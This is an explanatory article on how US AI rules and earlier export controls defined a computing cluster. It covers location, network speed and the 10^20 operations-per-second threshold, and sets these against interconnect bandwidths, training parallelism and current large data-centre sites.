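# Defining an AI computing cluster by location and network speed

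## Why would a rule on AI chips mention location and network speed?

An AI computing cluster is a set of specialised processors networked to work on one job. Companies use clusters of thousands of chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands, to train large AI models and run them for customers. Governments that want to know or limit who can train the most powerful models often focus on the chips, because chips are physical, expensive and countable.

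A rule that applies above a certain amount of computing power has to specify which chips to add together, because one company may own chips in many buildings. The 2023 US executive order on AI, for instance, added up machines only if they were in one datacenter and had network links faster than 100 Gbit/s. In rules of this kind, a cluster is a set of chips counted as one unit. A cluster test consists of the criteria that decide which chips belong to the cluster and whether it is large enough for the rule to apply. These criteria usually concern location, link speed and total capacity.

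### From the chip to the campus

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market that the American company NVIDIA dominates, or similar processors such as Google's TPUs. Several chips sit in one server, or node. A rack is a cabinet of nodes, a data centre building holds rows of racks, and a campus has several buildings. The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips, nodes and sites. A link's bandwidth is the amount of data it can carry per second, usually measured in gigabits (8 Gbit/s make 1 gigabyte per second, GB/s).

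Bandwidth drops sharply with distance from the chip. The table's figures for nodes, racks and buildings come from *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), which describes training models on NVIDIA's GB300 chip. The memory speed comes from NVIDIA's specifications for its newer Rubin chip, and the campus figure comes from Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026). The long-distance figure comes from *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an announcement by the storage vendor WEKA.

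| Level | Example | Typical bandwidth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | One Rubin GPU | About 150,000 Gbit/s between the processor and its own memory | NVIDIA |
| Node | 4 GB300 GPUs | 7,200 Gbit/s per chip | Fan and colleagues |
| Rack | 72 GB300 GPUs | 7,200 Gbit/s per chip | Fan and colleagues |
| Building | Thousands of GPUs | 800 Gbit/s per chip | Fan and colleagues |
| Campus | Several buildings | About 180 Gbit/s per chip if all send at once (800 ÷ 4.5) | Meta, for the ratio |
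| Separate sites | Two data centres 83 km apart | 136,000 Gbit/s, shared by every chip on the site | WEKA |

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which describes the company's Fairwater data centres, gives a speed of 1.8 terabytes per second for NVLink, the short-range NVIDIA link inside a rack. Fan and colleagues give 900 GB/s (7,200 Gbit/s). The larger figure adds both directions of travel, so a legal threshold that doesn't specify whether to count one direction or both is ambiguous by a factor of two. The figures also go out of date quickly. Rubin, now in full production, has a network bandwidth of 1,800 Gbit/s each way (0.45 terabytes per second counting both directions), more than double the GB300's rate.

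The zone of very fast links also varies in size. With NVIDIA's older H100, it covered a server of four or eight GPUs. With the GB300, it covers a rack of 72. Google's TPU 8t connects 9,600 chips in one "superpod" (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

An AI computing cluster can span several buildings. Meta's Prometheus design does, and the network inside each building has about 4.5 times as much capacity as its links to the layer that joins the buildings. The lower capacity between buildings is a design choice. According to *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026), Google's network for the TPU 8t can join 134,000 chips in a single "non-blocking" fabric. In such a fabric, the switches can carry every chip's traffic at full speed. Converge Digest reports that Meta once emptied five adjacent data centres to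 make room for one cluster of 129,000 H100s.

If 10,000 chips equally shared WEKA's 136,000 Gbit/s link between distant sites, each would get less than 14 Gbit/s. More fibre would raise that figure, but it would not shorten the delay, or latency. The round trip over 83 km takes 0.9 milliseconds, close to the time light needs to travel there and back through glass fibre. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* uses 9 microseconds for an exchange inside a cluster, a hundredth of that time.

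### Operations, and operations per second

Rules usually express computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. Total FLOP measures how much arithmetic a whole job takes, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast hardware can do it.

Manufacturers publish a peak rate, which a chip would reach if it never waited for data. For the H100 the peak is about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and analysts use this amount, one H100-equivalent, as a common unit. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion for the same format, but a footnote specifies that this figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips zeros in the data. The datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) halves it for ordinary work. The number format changes the peak even more, so a capacity threshold means little unless the rule names a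 format. The H100's listed peak ranges from 67 trillion FLOP/s on the 64-bit numbers used in scientific computing to 3,958 trillion on 8-bit numbers with sparsity, a 59-fold difference.

Real training runs fall well short of their chips' peak computing rate, largely because the chips spend time waiting for data. Model FLOP utilisation is the share of the peak rate that goes to useful computation. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s at about 38% utilisation, according to *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a paper on predicting the performance of such systems. Those chips had a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s and achieved about 6 × 10^18. Over the run's roughly two months, that comes to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a utilisation range of 40% to 70% for frontier models.

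The rate a cluster achieves depends on its software as well as its wiring. On 1,024 identical chips, Fan and colleagues trained a cut-down version of one model 1.55 times as fast as an existing NVIDIA program did, mainly by timing the exchanges between chips better. Regulators therefore have good reason to count peak capacity, which anyone can work out from a parts list. But peak capacity is the same for ten thousand chips stored in a warehouse as for ten thousand in a working cluster, so regulators cannot use it to determine whether the chips can work together.

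### Why training chips have to exchange data

Training a language model means adjusting a very long list of numbers, its parameters, in small steps. In each step, the hardware runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, works out how to change each parameter to reduce that error (the gradient), and applies the changes. Steps have to run one after another because each starts from the parameters updated in the previous one. Dividing the work of each step among many chips is therefore the way to finish sooner.

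A large model also has to be divided among chips because it doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Fan and colleagues tested a model with two trillion parameters, which take up 4,000 GB at two bytes each. A GB300 chip has about 298 GB of memory.

Engineers divide the work in three main ways. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, covers all three using the same small model (128 million parameters in 12 layers) on eight GPUs.

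In **data parallelism**, every chip holds a full copy of the model, processes different text and computes its own gradients. The chips must average these gradients before updating the parameters so that all copies stay identical. In the example, they merge 256 megabytes (MB) of gradients, at two bytes per parameter. The amount of data grows with the model, but the exchange is infrequent because it happens only once per update.

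**Pipeline parallelism** splits the model into consecutive groups of layers, with one group on each chip. Each chip passes its intermediate results to the next, and the gradients then travel back through the chips in reverse order. Chips communicate only with their neighbours, and about 50 MB crosses each boundary in each direction per batch. Each chip must wait for its input, so engineers feed the batch through in small pieces to keep all the chips busy.

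**Tensor parallelism** splits the calculation inside each layer. No chip has a complete result for the layer until all of them have combined their parts. They do this twice per layer on the way forward and twice on the way back. In the example, eight chips combine 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds going forward and every 3 milliseconds going back.

Tensor parallelism needs by far the fastest links. With the tutorial's timings, and a standard method of merging in which chips pass pieces around a ring, each chip sends on average about 310 Gbit/s under tensor parallelism and about 2.5 Gbit/s under data parallelism. A boundary in the simplest kind of pipeline carries about 1 Gbit/s. These averages understate what the links must handle, because the traffic comes in bursts while chips wait. The model is also tiny by current standards, at 128 million parameters. Even so, the gap of more than a hundredfold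 illustrates how much more bandwidth tensor parallelism needs. Latency also slows tensor parallelism, because its exchanges are so frequent that a 0.9-millisecond delay would take up much of the time between them.

Large training runs combine these methods of parallelism and match them to the hardware. Epoch AI gives the example of Falcon-180B, which used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 GPUs (64 × 8 × 8). Tensor parallelism normally stays inside the node or rack, where the links are fastest, while pipeline and data parallelism run across the slower network between racks. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks, add another exchange of data in every layer to route the text and collect the results.

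This layering matters for regulation because, if a training run has to cross a slow link, the obvious choice is to use that link for merging copies under data parallelism.

### What a cluster test stands in for

The case for a cluster test is that linked chips can work together on one large model. Ten thousand unlinked chips could work on ten thousand separate small models, but they could not easily be combined to work on a large one. On 12,288 linked GB300s, Fan and colleagues reached 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and each chip kept 98% of the speed it had in a group of 4,096. At that rate, a job the size of Llama 3.1 405B, about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would take around 27 days. One such chip on its own would need about 900 years. Linked clusters of this size are now a commercial product. Rojas (2026), in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, reports that the cloud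 company Lambda has connected more than 10,000 GPUs at its Quebec campus.

A regulator therefore cares whether a set of chips can work as one machine. This is hard to judge from outside because it depends on the model and the software. Link speed is a usable substitute because it appears in equipment specifications. Location is another, because short distances keep latency low and make high bandwidth cheap; Microsoft built its Fairwater data centres on two storeys partly to shorten the cables. Location also makes a rule easier to administer. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that training has historically taken place in single large data centres, which are easy to detect and belong to few owners.

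The argument applies to training one large model. It is weaker for running a finished model, because separate racks can serve separate customers with little traffic between them. It also fits some newer kinds of training less well. Microsoft describes a shift from a single large job to a mix that includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, each with its own network requirements. If a rule were meant to limit a country's total AI capacity, there would be much less reason for it to cover how the chips are linked.

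### The same chips in one site or in five

A per-site threshold applies to each site or cluster separately, while an aggregate threshold applies to the combined total of an owner's, a developer's or a country's chips, wherever they are.

Suppose a rule sets a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, measured on 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At one site, those chips exceed the threshold if it applies per site. If the owner splits them evenly across five sites, each site has 8,000 chips and 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so a per-site threshold covers none of them. A threshold on the owner's combined computing power covers the chips in both cases, because the total is still 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

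Counting the five sites separately is fairly accurate if they have only ordinary internet connections and each trains its own models. If they have enough fibre between them to train one model, they work as a single machine, and the per-site rule wrongly counts them as five. The aggregate threshold ignores the links, so it would cover the owner even if the sites never exchanged any data.

A cluster test can therefore make two kinds of error. A miss occurs when the rule leaves out a set of chips that can train one model together, and a false alarm occurs when it covers a set that cannot. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, though the distances between those buildings are not public. A test confined to one building could produce misses because it would have split the chips used for each model into separate clusters.

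The protein-simulation project Folding@Home ran on home computers lent by volunteers, including some 280,000 GPUs at its peak, and was the first pool of computers to pass 10^18 FLOP/s. A threshold at that level with no condition on network speed would have covered it by mistake. Its thousands of scattered machines worked on small independent pieces of the work, and Kryś and colleagues warn against reading its raw FLOP/s as capacity for AI training.

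Changing the criteria usually reduces either false alarms or misses at the expense of the other. Raising the required link speed exempts more loosely connected machines but also more of the capable ones, and dropping the location requirement does the reverse. The two errors aren't equally harmful. A false alarm burdens an owner with reports or licences that serve little purpose, while a miss leaves the regulator unaware of the kind of system the rule exists to find. The right speed also changes over time. Low-communication training methods can cut the traffic between copies of a model by as much as a factor of 500, so a link that is too slow for training when officials draft a rule may be fast enough a few years later.

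## What did the 2023 executive order and the 2024 draft rule count as a cluster?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from two groups. The first was companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The second was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained models on it. This included cloud companies that only rented out the chips in their clusters.

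The order left the permanent thresholds to the Secretary, who was to consult the defence, energy, foreign and intelligence departments and update the figures regularly. Until the Secretary set them, interim thresholds applied. For models, the threshold was 10^26 total training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster had to meet all three conditions in section 4.2(b)(ii). Its machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and their "theoretical maximum" capacity "for training AI" had to be 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

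### "A single datacenter"

The 2023 order's definitions section covers 33 terms but not "datacenter" or "computing cluster", so "datacenter" could mean one building, a fenced campus, or several campuses in the same town.

The choice matters most for owners with neighbouring buildings. Suppose a company has two buildings on one campus, each with a capacity of 6 × 10^19 operations per second. If each building counts as a datacenter, the company has nothing to report, but if the whole campus counts as one, the company has a reportable cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second.

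Data centre trackers also disagree about where one site ends and another begins. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) treats a data centre as a "building or campus-level" facility. *Data Centers 2026*, by the newsletter datacenterrichness, describes a ranking that counts several Google campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, as one site, including those across the state line in Council Bluffs, Iowa. Epoch AI lists Google's Omaha, Council Bluffs (East) and Papillion facilities separately, at about 140,000, 160,000 and 80,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026. The threshold of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 101,000 H100-equivalents, so the facility in Papillion, a suburb of Omaha, exceeds it only if grouped with the other two, for a total of about 380,000.

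### "Transitively connected"

Two machines are transitively connected if they are linked directly or through a chain of other machines, and every link is fast enough. Some condition like this is necessary because engineers almost never wire every server in a large data centre directly to every other. Instead, servers connect to switches, which connect to more switches. The order doesn't specify whether a switch is a "machine", but the clause would cover hardly anything if switches couldn't be part of the chain.

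The condition's weakness is that it requires only a path between machines, no matter how many chips share it. If a single 200 Gbit/s link joined two halls with 50,500 H100s each, all 101,000 chips would belong to one cluster, because every link in the chain is faster than 100 Gbit/s. Without that link, the rule would cover neither hall. But if every chip in one hall used the link at once, each would get about 0.004 Gbit/s, compared with 800 Gbit/s per chip inside a modern building. Sending the gradients of a two-trillion-parameter model across once, at two bytes per parameter, would take 160 seconds.

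### "Over 100 Gbit/s"

The order doesn't specify what the 100 Gbit/s applies to. It could be a single port, all the ports of a server together, or the whole bundle of cables between two parts of a building. It also doesn't specify whether to add the speeds in both directions.

Network ports come in standard speeds, including 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gbit/s. If the limit applies per port, "over 100" therefore means 200 or more in practice, and a network built entirely from 100 Gbit/s ports isn't covered. If the limit applies per server, a server with eight such ports is well over it, because it can send 800 Gbit/s in total. Under a per-port limit, an owner could avoid being covered by using more of the slower ports, but would need extra switches and cabling.

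The ambiguity makes little difference inside one building for the newest AI clusters, because each GB300 chip has 800 Gbit/s of network bandwidth to itself. It matters for older hardware and for the links between buildings, where a large bundle of cables may give each chip only a small share of the total bandwidth.

### 10^20 operations per second

"Theoretical maximum" means the peak rate, which depends on the number format. The order doesn't name a format, and it counts both integer and floating-point operations. The words "for training AI" may narrow the choice a little by excluding formats that developers use only to run finished models.

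The order also doesn't mention sparsity, which doubles the H100's advertised rate, though a literal reading of "theoretical maximum" would include it. The order's definition of a floating-point operation covers assigning a value, which chipmakers leave out of their ratings. The clause requires a capacity "of" 10^20, without "at least" or "more than", but readers have sensibly taken it as a minimum.

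The clause is also ambiguous because it describes a computing cluster that "has a set of machines" in one datacenter. This could mean that the set is the cluster, or that the cluster can be larger than the set. Under the second reading, an owner with a qualifying set in one building might have to report the capacity of everything connected to it. The first reading fits the rest of section 4.2 better, because owners had to report each cluster's location and the computing power available in it.

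The order used the same test again in Section 4.2(c), which called for rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious hacking. Under the interim definition, a model counted only if it took more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster meeting all three conditions. A foreign customer who split a 10^26 run between two datacenters would therefore have fallen outside the definition, however fast the connection between them. The domestic duty to report models depended on total operations alone, so splitting a run would not have avoided it.

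### What the Commerce Department changed

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, announced a draft rule on 9 September 2024 in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*. The text appeared two days later in the Federal Register (2024). The draft kept the 10^20 figure but changed most of the surrounding wording.

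The 2024 draft rule dropped the executive order's co-location requirement and raised the required link speed from over 100 to over 300 Gbit/s. Capacity had to be greater than 10^20 operations per second "without sparsity", and a note specified that one multiply-accumulate, the step D = A × B + C that makes up most of the arithmetic in AI, counts as two operations. Chipmakers already count it that way. Counting it as one would have halved a cluster's stated capacity, so the note and the sparsity clause each removed a possible twofold error. The draft rule did not specify a number format.

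BIS gave no reason for dropping co-location or for choosing 300 Gbit/s. The new limit falls between two standard port speeds, so it would have exempted networks with 200 Gbit/s ports and covered those with 400 Gbit/s or more. BIS seems to have wanted to exclude older or general-purpose data centres and keep those built for AI training.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), described the draft's threshold as higher than the order's. The draft did require faster links, but it was also broader because it had no location condition. Under the draft, the company with two buildings at 6 × 10^19 each would have had one cluster if links faster than 300 Gbit/s joined them, whether or not the buildings counted as one "datacenter". In principle, the same applied to buildings in different cities joined by long-distance fibre, but the draft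 still required "data center networking", and BIS didn't say whether that includes a cable between two data centres.

A higher speed threshold also makes it matter more how speed is measured. In a design like that of Meta's Prometheus, a chip with an 800 Gbit/s port gets only about 180 Gbit/s to other buildings when all chips send at once. Both speeds pass the order's test, but only the port speed would pass the draft rule's, so a company with such a design could have argued that each building was a separate cluster.

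Public comments on the draft, due by 11 October 2024, said little about how to define a cluster. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, addressed the definition most directly. It proposed a registry of large groups of chips in the United States, but used the order's definition of such groups, which required a single datacenter and 100 Gbit/s networking. The registry was meant to show computing capacity spread across the country, but it would have left out an owner with several smaller sites, so the definition in BIS's draft would have suited it better.

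Two trade associations asked for a common way to count operations. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) and SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) both recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Those principles cover the total computation used to train a model, so they would have helped with the 10^26 threshold but not with a cluster's peak rate, which is ambiguous because no number format is specified.

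### California's version

California legislators had already written a test for a cluster that had no location condition. Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have placed safety duties on developers of very large models. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 1047*, the bill would also have required cluster operators to check who their customers were and to be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model.

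The bill's text, as archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines a computing cluster as a set of machines transitively connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of "at least" 10^20 operations per second, that "can be used for training artificial intelligence". The California Senate's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an earlier committee analysis, has the same definition. So the bill's drafters kept the order's speed and capacity, added the missing "at least", and left out the datacenter condition.

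| | Executive order (2023) | Commerce draft rule (2024) | SB 1047 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Single datacenter | No condition | No condition |
| Link speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s |
| Capacity, operations per second | 10^20 | More than 10^20 | At least 10^20 |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Multiply-accumulate | Not mentioned | Two operations | Not mentioned |
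| Number format | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

California's SB 1047 had the broadest test of the three. It used the lower speed threshold and set no condition on location, so any set of chips that met the order's test would also have met the bill's. This breadth mattered more in California because the bill would have required operators to do more than report.

### What owners had to disclose

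Under the order, cluster owners had to report only each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. BIS began collecting information on 26 January 2024 with a mandatory survey sent to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models, a narrower group than the owners of large clusters.

The draft rule would have replaced the survey with quarterly reporting. A "covered U.S. person" would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October to report any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster above the threshold, including those planned for the next six months. The term meant any American company, organisation or individual, or anyone located in the country. BIS would then send questions, and recipients would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an unclear one. Mayer Brown notes that failure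 to report could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford 100,000 AI chips, so the prison term was probably the main deterrent.

The draft listed four topics for BIS's questions: training activities, possession of the model's parameters, safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. All four concerned models and their risks, and none mentioned a cluster's location or how its owner had wired it. BIS could have asked about these anyway, since the list was not exhaustive. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, recommended in its comment that BIS add a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters (MIRI, 2024).

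The answers to MIRI's proposed questions would have provided much of the information needed to judge whether a set of chips can work together. They would have included an inventory of chip types and quantities, the interconnect specifications between chips, total power use, and the shares of the cluster used for training and for running models. MIRI also wanted cloud companies to provide data on customers below the reporting threshold, since a customer might be splitting its work to stay under it. BIS could have used the interconnect specifications to revise the network-speed threshold based on real networks.

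The draft rule also left unclear whether companies had to keep reporting a cluster that stayed in operation. Its text applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a cluster, which are all one-time events. Under the explanatory notes, however, companies would file every quarter for as long as they met the requirements, with a short notice if nothing had changed. CCIA and SIIA both asked BIS to clarify this, and CCIA proposed that after a first full report, owners only confirm that the cluster was still operating. The government would have lost little information this way, provided that new chips and faster links counted as changes.

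The draft rule's definition of a covered person includes a US company's foreign branches but doesn't mention subsidiaries. The law firm Steptoe inferred in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* that the definition excludes them. If so, a company that held an overseas data centre through a local subsidiary might not have had to report that site.

BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. The trade associations divided that total by 15 to get about 333 hours per company, which CCIA called a vast underestimate.

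A range starting at zero was reasonable in September 2024. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records at the time was Colossus 1, now owned by SpaceXAI, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 990 trillion operations per second each, these gave the site a capacity of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, about 1% below the threshold. At the H100's 8-bit rate, the same site had almost twice the required capacity. At least two other sites in the records, Google's at Papillion and New Albany, would also have exceeded the threshold if their chips gained as much from the smaller format. The choice of number format alone could therefore decide whether the rule covered no companies or several of the largest in the industry.

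### How large is a cluster of 10^20?

To find the number of chips in a threshold cluster, divide 10^20 by the peak rate of one chip. For the H100 at 16 bits without sparsity, 10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) gives about 101,000 chips. The table gives the number for other formats and for NVIDIA's current Rubin chip, which the company rates at 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits for training.

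The last column shows how long the resulting cluster would take to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models, if the developer trained at 16-bit precision and achieved 40% of the peak rate.

| Chip and counting method | Peak, trillion operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 | Days for a 10^26 run at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 990 | 101,000 | 29 |
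| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 50,500 | 58 |
| H100, 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,300 | 116 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4,000 | 25,000 | 29 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35,000 | 2,860 | 253 |

In the first row, a cluster running at 40% of 10^20 operations per second does 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so it would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10^26. The rows below show that the counting method changes the kind of machine the rule covers. If operations are counted at 16 bits, a cluster of Rubins that just meets the threshold would draw about 62 megawatts, based on NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 chips for a 100-megawatt site. If they are counted at 4 bits, it would draw about 7 megawatts and fit into 40 racks of 72 chips. This smaller cluster would need more than eight months for a training run that the larger one finishes in one month, unless the developer could train at lower precision too.

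To keep the threshold's meaning stable, a regulator would therefore have to specify the number format, and probably review that choice with each generation of chips. The gap between formats is growing. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while a Rubin is almost nine times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. A 16-bit count will understate what a cluster can do if developers increasingly train at low precision, but if they don't, a 4-bit count will cover many data centres that pose no particular concern.

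Chaudhry argued that 10^20 operations per second was too high. He calculated that a cluster this fast could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 11 days and train a biological model with 10^23 operations in 1,000 seconds. He suggested that 10^19 might be more appropriate because it is the nearest power of ten to the rate needed to finish the 10^26 run in one quarter. His figures assume that chips run at their full peak rate, which they don't in practice. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 29 days at 10^20 and 289 days at 10^19. Finishing it within a quarter at that utilisation takes a peak rate of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, or 32,000 H100s at 16 bits.

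The argument still holds at the corrected figure. An owner with 50,000 H100s, measured at 16-bit precision, did not have to report a cluster under the order, but could have completed a training run above the model threshold in about two months. The separate duty to report training runs filled this gap for companies that trained their own models. The gap was larger for cloud companies, whose chips might serve several customers in turn, because the cluster report was the only part of the domestic scheme aimed at owners who did no training.

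### Which sites exceed 10^20 now?

The capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, according to Epoch AI. The threshold, about 101,000 H100-equivalents, roughly matched the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024. By mid-June 2026, about 25 sites in Epoch AI's records exceeded it. The table lists some of them with their capacity at the end of May, measured at 16-bit precision without sparsity.

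| Site | H100-equivalents | Capacity, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 7.5 × 10^20 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 | 6.8 × 10^20 |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 560,000 | 5.5 × 10^20 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 510,000 | 5.0 × 10^20 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 450,000 | 4.5 × 10^20 |
| Google Pryor (North) | 310,000 | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 130,000 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
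| Google The Dalles | 110,000 | 1.1 × 10^20 |

The order of the list changes quickly. By November 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by available power, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and Abilene at 824.

Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. It reports that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site like The Dalles, at 1.1 times the threshold, could well be below it. The larger sites are safely above the threshold.

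The worldwide count is probably higher than 25. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database also concentrates on sites planned for roughly 100 megawatts or more. That cut-off was sensible for H100s, but 25,000 Rubins reach the 10^20 threshold at about 62 megawatts, so the database may miss smaller sites that exceed the threshold with the newest chips.

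However, a site can have high capacity without containing a cluster as the order defines it. The links between its machines must also be fast enough, and Epoch AI doesn't test for this. It notes that owners can divide a facility among users or run many jobs in it at once. Colossus 1 and its peers were built for training, and their networks are very likely fast enough. A large site that mainly serves chatbots to customers might consist of several separate networks, each under 10^20 operations per second.

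About ten companies run the sites above the threshold, so the burden of reporting would still fall on a small group. But the threshold is less selective than it was. In 2024 it would have covered only the largest AI data centre, or none. Today it would cover sites that differ in capacity by a factor of seven, and BIS would need the reported capacities to tell which ones mattered most. The order allowed for such changes by instructing the Secretary to update the thresholds regularly.

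### Current legal status

None of the three texts is in force. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) now lists it as defunct. Commerce had not issued a final version of its rule by then. The revocation removed the instruction for Commerce to ask about clusters but did not by itself take away its power to do so, because the draft rule also rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government survey industries that matter for national defence.

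SB 1047 reached California's governor on 9 September 2024, the day BIS announced its draft rule. Plural Policy, a legislative tracker, records his veto on 29 September. Exactly a year later, the state enacted a successor, SB 53. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and sets up a system for reporting serious incidents. Its main duties fall on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed duties on cluster operators.

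## What happened when earlier export rules judged computers by volume or links?

US export controls had to settle which processors count as one computer before the 2023 executive order did. They have long required licences for sending powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, and most powerful computers consist of many well-connected processors. Between 1991 and 2023, officials tried discounting processors with slow links, ignoring some types of link, measuring the space a machine occupied and setting a minimum data rate for each chip.

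### Composite Theoretical Performance

From August 1991 to April 2006, the Commerce Department rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), a peak rate in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The method appears in *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the department's list of controlled goods. The 2001 edition covered computers above 6,500 MTOPS, although exceptions let exporters ship many of them abroad without an individual licence.

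The calculation had three steps. The exporter first worked out how many additions or multiplications each computing element, typically one arithmetic unit, could do per second. The exporter then multiplied this rate by 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the length of the numbers in bits. The multiplier is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers, so the formula dealt explicitly with number formats, which the 2023 order did not. If the computer had more than one element, the third step combined their scores, from the fastest to the slowest:

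CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP is the score of one element after the first two steps, and C is a coefficient for the strength of its connection to the others. The fastest element counted in full. If the elements shared memory, each of the others counted at 0.75. If they didn't, C depended on how many elements there were and how fast their data channels ran:

- C started at 0.75 for the 2nd to 32nd elements, 0.60 for the 33rd to 64th, 0.45 for the 65th to 256th and 0.30 for any beyond that.
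- The exporter then multiplied C by S/20, up to a maximum of 1, where S is the combined speed in megabytes per second (MB/s) of all the data channels connected to the element.

An element with 10 MB/s of channels therefore received half the credit of one with 20 MB/s. This made CTP an early form of bandwidth-weighted counting, in which a chip counts for less if it has slow links to the other chips. The one exception was that the speed discount didn't apply to the 2nd to 12th elements if they scored more than 50 MTOPS each, so link speed didn't affect the CTP of a machine with a dozen fast processors.

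Suppose a machine has 100 processors, each with one computing element of 150 MTOPS and its own memory. Simple addition gives 15,000 MTOPS. The table shows the CTP for different channel speeds.

| Channel speed per processor | CTP, MTOPS | Share of the simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MB/s | 3,278 | 22% |
| 10 MB/s | 5,168 | 34% |
| 20 MB/s | 8,948 | 60% |
| 2,000 MB/s | 8,948 | 60% |

Changing only the link speed moves this machine across the 6,500 MTOPS line, but speeds above 20 MB/s (0.16 Gbit/s) do not raise the score further. That cap was already out of date by 2001. The same edition of the list separately controlled special equipment for linking computers at more than 1.25 GB/s, over 60 times the cap. Once most machines had channels faster than 20 MB/s, the formula no longer distinguished them by link speed, and only the number of processors still reduced the score.

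The speed discount also never applied to ordinary clusters. Under Note 4 to the formula, exporters were not to add up computers connected by local or wide area networks, by shared input and output devices, or by any link that relied on software. Note 5 required them to add up elements that shared memory and were built to be combined, or that ran together on "specially designed hardware". The 100 processors in the example would have scored 8,948 MTOPS in a purpose-built cabinet with fast channels, but 150 MTOPS in 100 PCs on an office network, because each PC counted separately.

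This distinction was probably reasonable at first. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) notes that high-performance computers were still almost exclusively stand-alone machines in 1994. This was no longer true by the end of the decade.

### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

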